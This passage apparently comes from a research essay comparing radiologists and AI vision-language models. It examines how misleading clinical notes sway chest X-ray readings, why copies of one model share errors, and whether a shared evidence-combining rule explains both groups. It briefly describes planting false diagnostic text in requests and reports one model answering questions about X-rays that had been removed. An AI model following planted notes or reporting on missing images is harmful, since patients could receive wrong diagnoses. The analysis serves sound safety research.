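Radiologists also seem to consider who made a claim. Second readers in Scotland agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and in Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected more of an AI's errors when they knew an AI had made the first reading. Trusting some sources less than others is sensible, but it protects a reader only if the source is labelled honestly, and someone who plants a false diagnosis can attribute it to a radiologist.

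Doubting a claim because it doesn't fit the image is a separate skill. The radiologist who rejected 94 percent of the false premises in Jiang and colleagues' test evidently had it, although a test full of false premises encourages suspicion. The same radiologist might check less carefully in ordinary work, where nearly every note is accurate.

### Copies of one model

Two copies of one model usually make the same mistake with the same scan and note, while two radiologists can make different ones. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test of eight systems, 88 pairings of an X-ray and a finding appeared more than once, with identical input each time. Six systems answered all 88 consistently, and the other two answered 87 and 84 consistently. This was expected because the researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer. Adding randomness would make copies differ on close decisions,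 but a note that pushes one copy strongly towards a wrong answer would still push the others the same way.

The two radiologists gave the same answer in 162 of the 200 cases. From their accuracy, one made 28 errors and the other 36. For the answers to agree in exactly 162 cases, they must have made 13 errors in common:

28 + 36 − 2 × 13 = 38 disagreements.

If the two radiologists' errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about five, not 13. Radiologists therefore also tend to make the same errors, presumably on difficult X-rays, though some of the 13 may be cases where the label is wrong. They would share more errors if both read the same misleading note. Even so, the second radiologist disagreed with 15 of the first one's 28 errors, whereas a second copy of the same model, with the same input and settings, would have exposed almost none of the first copy's errors.

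A misleading phrase is more dangerous when many hospitals use the same model. If a software fault adds the phrase to every request, all the copies of the model could be wrong in the same way, with no disagreement to investigate. Among radiologists, some will follow the phrase and others won't, and their disagreement may reveal the problem.

Checking one model's answer with another model helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the cases that clinicians also answered, all 22 models in Nadkarni and Omar's study chose the suggested diagnosis more than half the time. Gemma 4 26B chose it every time, so it would have agreed whenever any of the other 21 made this error.

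### One rule or different causes

The similarities may arise because models and radiologists combine evidence by roughly the same rule. The cue-combination formula predicts that text will matter more when the image is unclear, that true text will help on average, and that a source the reader trusts will have more influence. All three predictions hold for both models and radiologists. If this explanation is right, the models' higher error rates might mostly reflect how little information they get from scans, and better image reading would narrow the gap.

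The formula has been properly tested only on models. Branch and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a test on radiologists, because it recorded estimates from the random number alone, from the mammogram alone and from both, but it had too few readings to be conclusive. Even if the formula fit radiologists' estimates well, that would not show that people and models work the same way internally, since any system that uses evidence sensibly will come close to Bayes' rule.

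The causes also seem to differ. Some models copy a false count through a few attention heads in their first layers, and merely describing one eye condition to a small model made it worse at recognising another. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart in radiologists. Radiologists benefited from a history mainly when they read it before the image, whereas the order would not matter if they simply added up the evidence.

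Models and radiologists differ most clearly when the evidence is missing. Jiang and colleagues greyed out the part of the image needed to answer the question. The radiologist recognised in 87 percent of cases that the question could no longer be answered, compared with 49 percent for the best model. Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray altogether. A radiologist might believe a note too readily, but would be very unlikely to report on a missing X-ray. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about a finding, but Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64 percent of its original correct answers.

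Using the same names for both kinds of error can hide such differences. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes models' mistakes in terms of human biases, including availability bias. In people, this means judging something likely because examples come easily to mind. The paper applies the term to GPT-5, which tended to mistake unusual chest conditions for common acute ones such as pneumonia, probably because its training data contained so many of those. A radiologist might make the same wrong diagnosis, but would need a different remedy from the model, whose developer could change the training data.

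The two explanations are compatible, because the formula describes how evidence from text and image adds up but not why a reader draws a certain amount from each or gives one more weight. An experiment could test how well the shared rule describes both groups by giving radiologists and models the same scans alone, the same notes alone, and then both together. If the first two sets of answers predicted the third equally well for people and models, the rule would describe both well. If radiologists' answers also depended on whether the note came before or after the scan, the rule would need an extra term for them.
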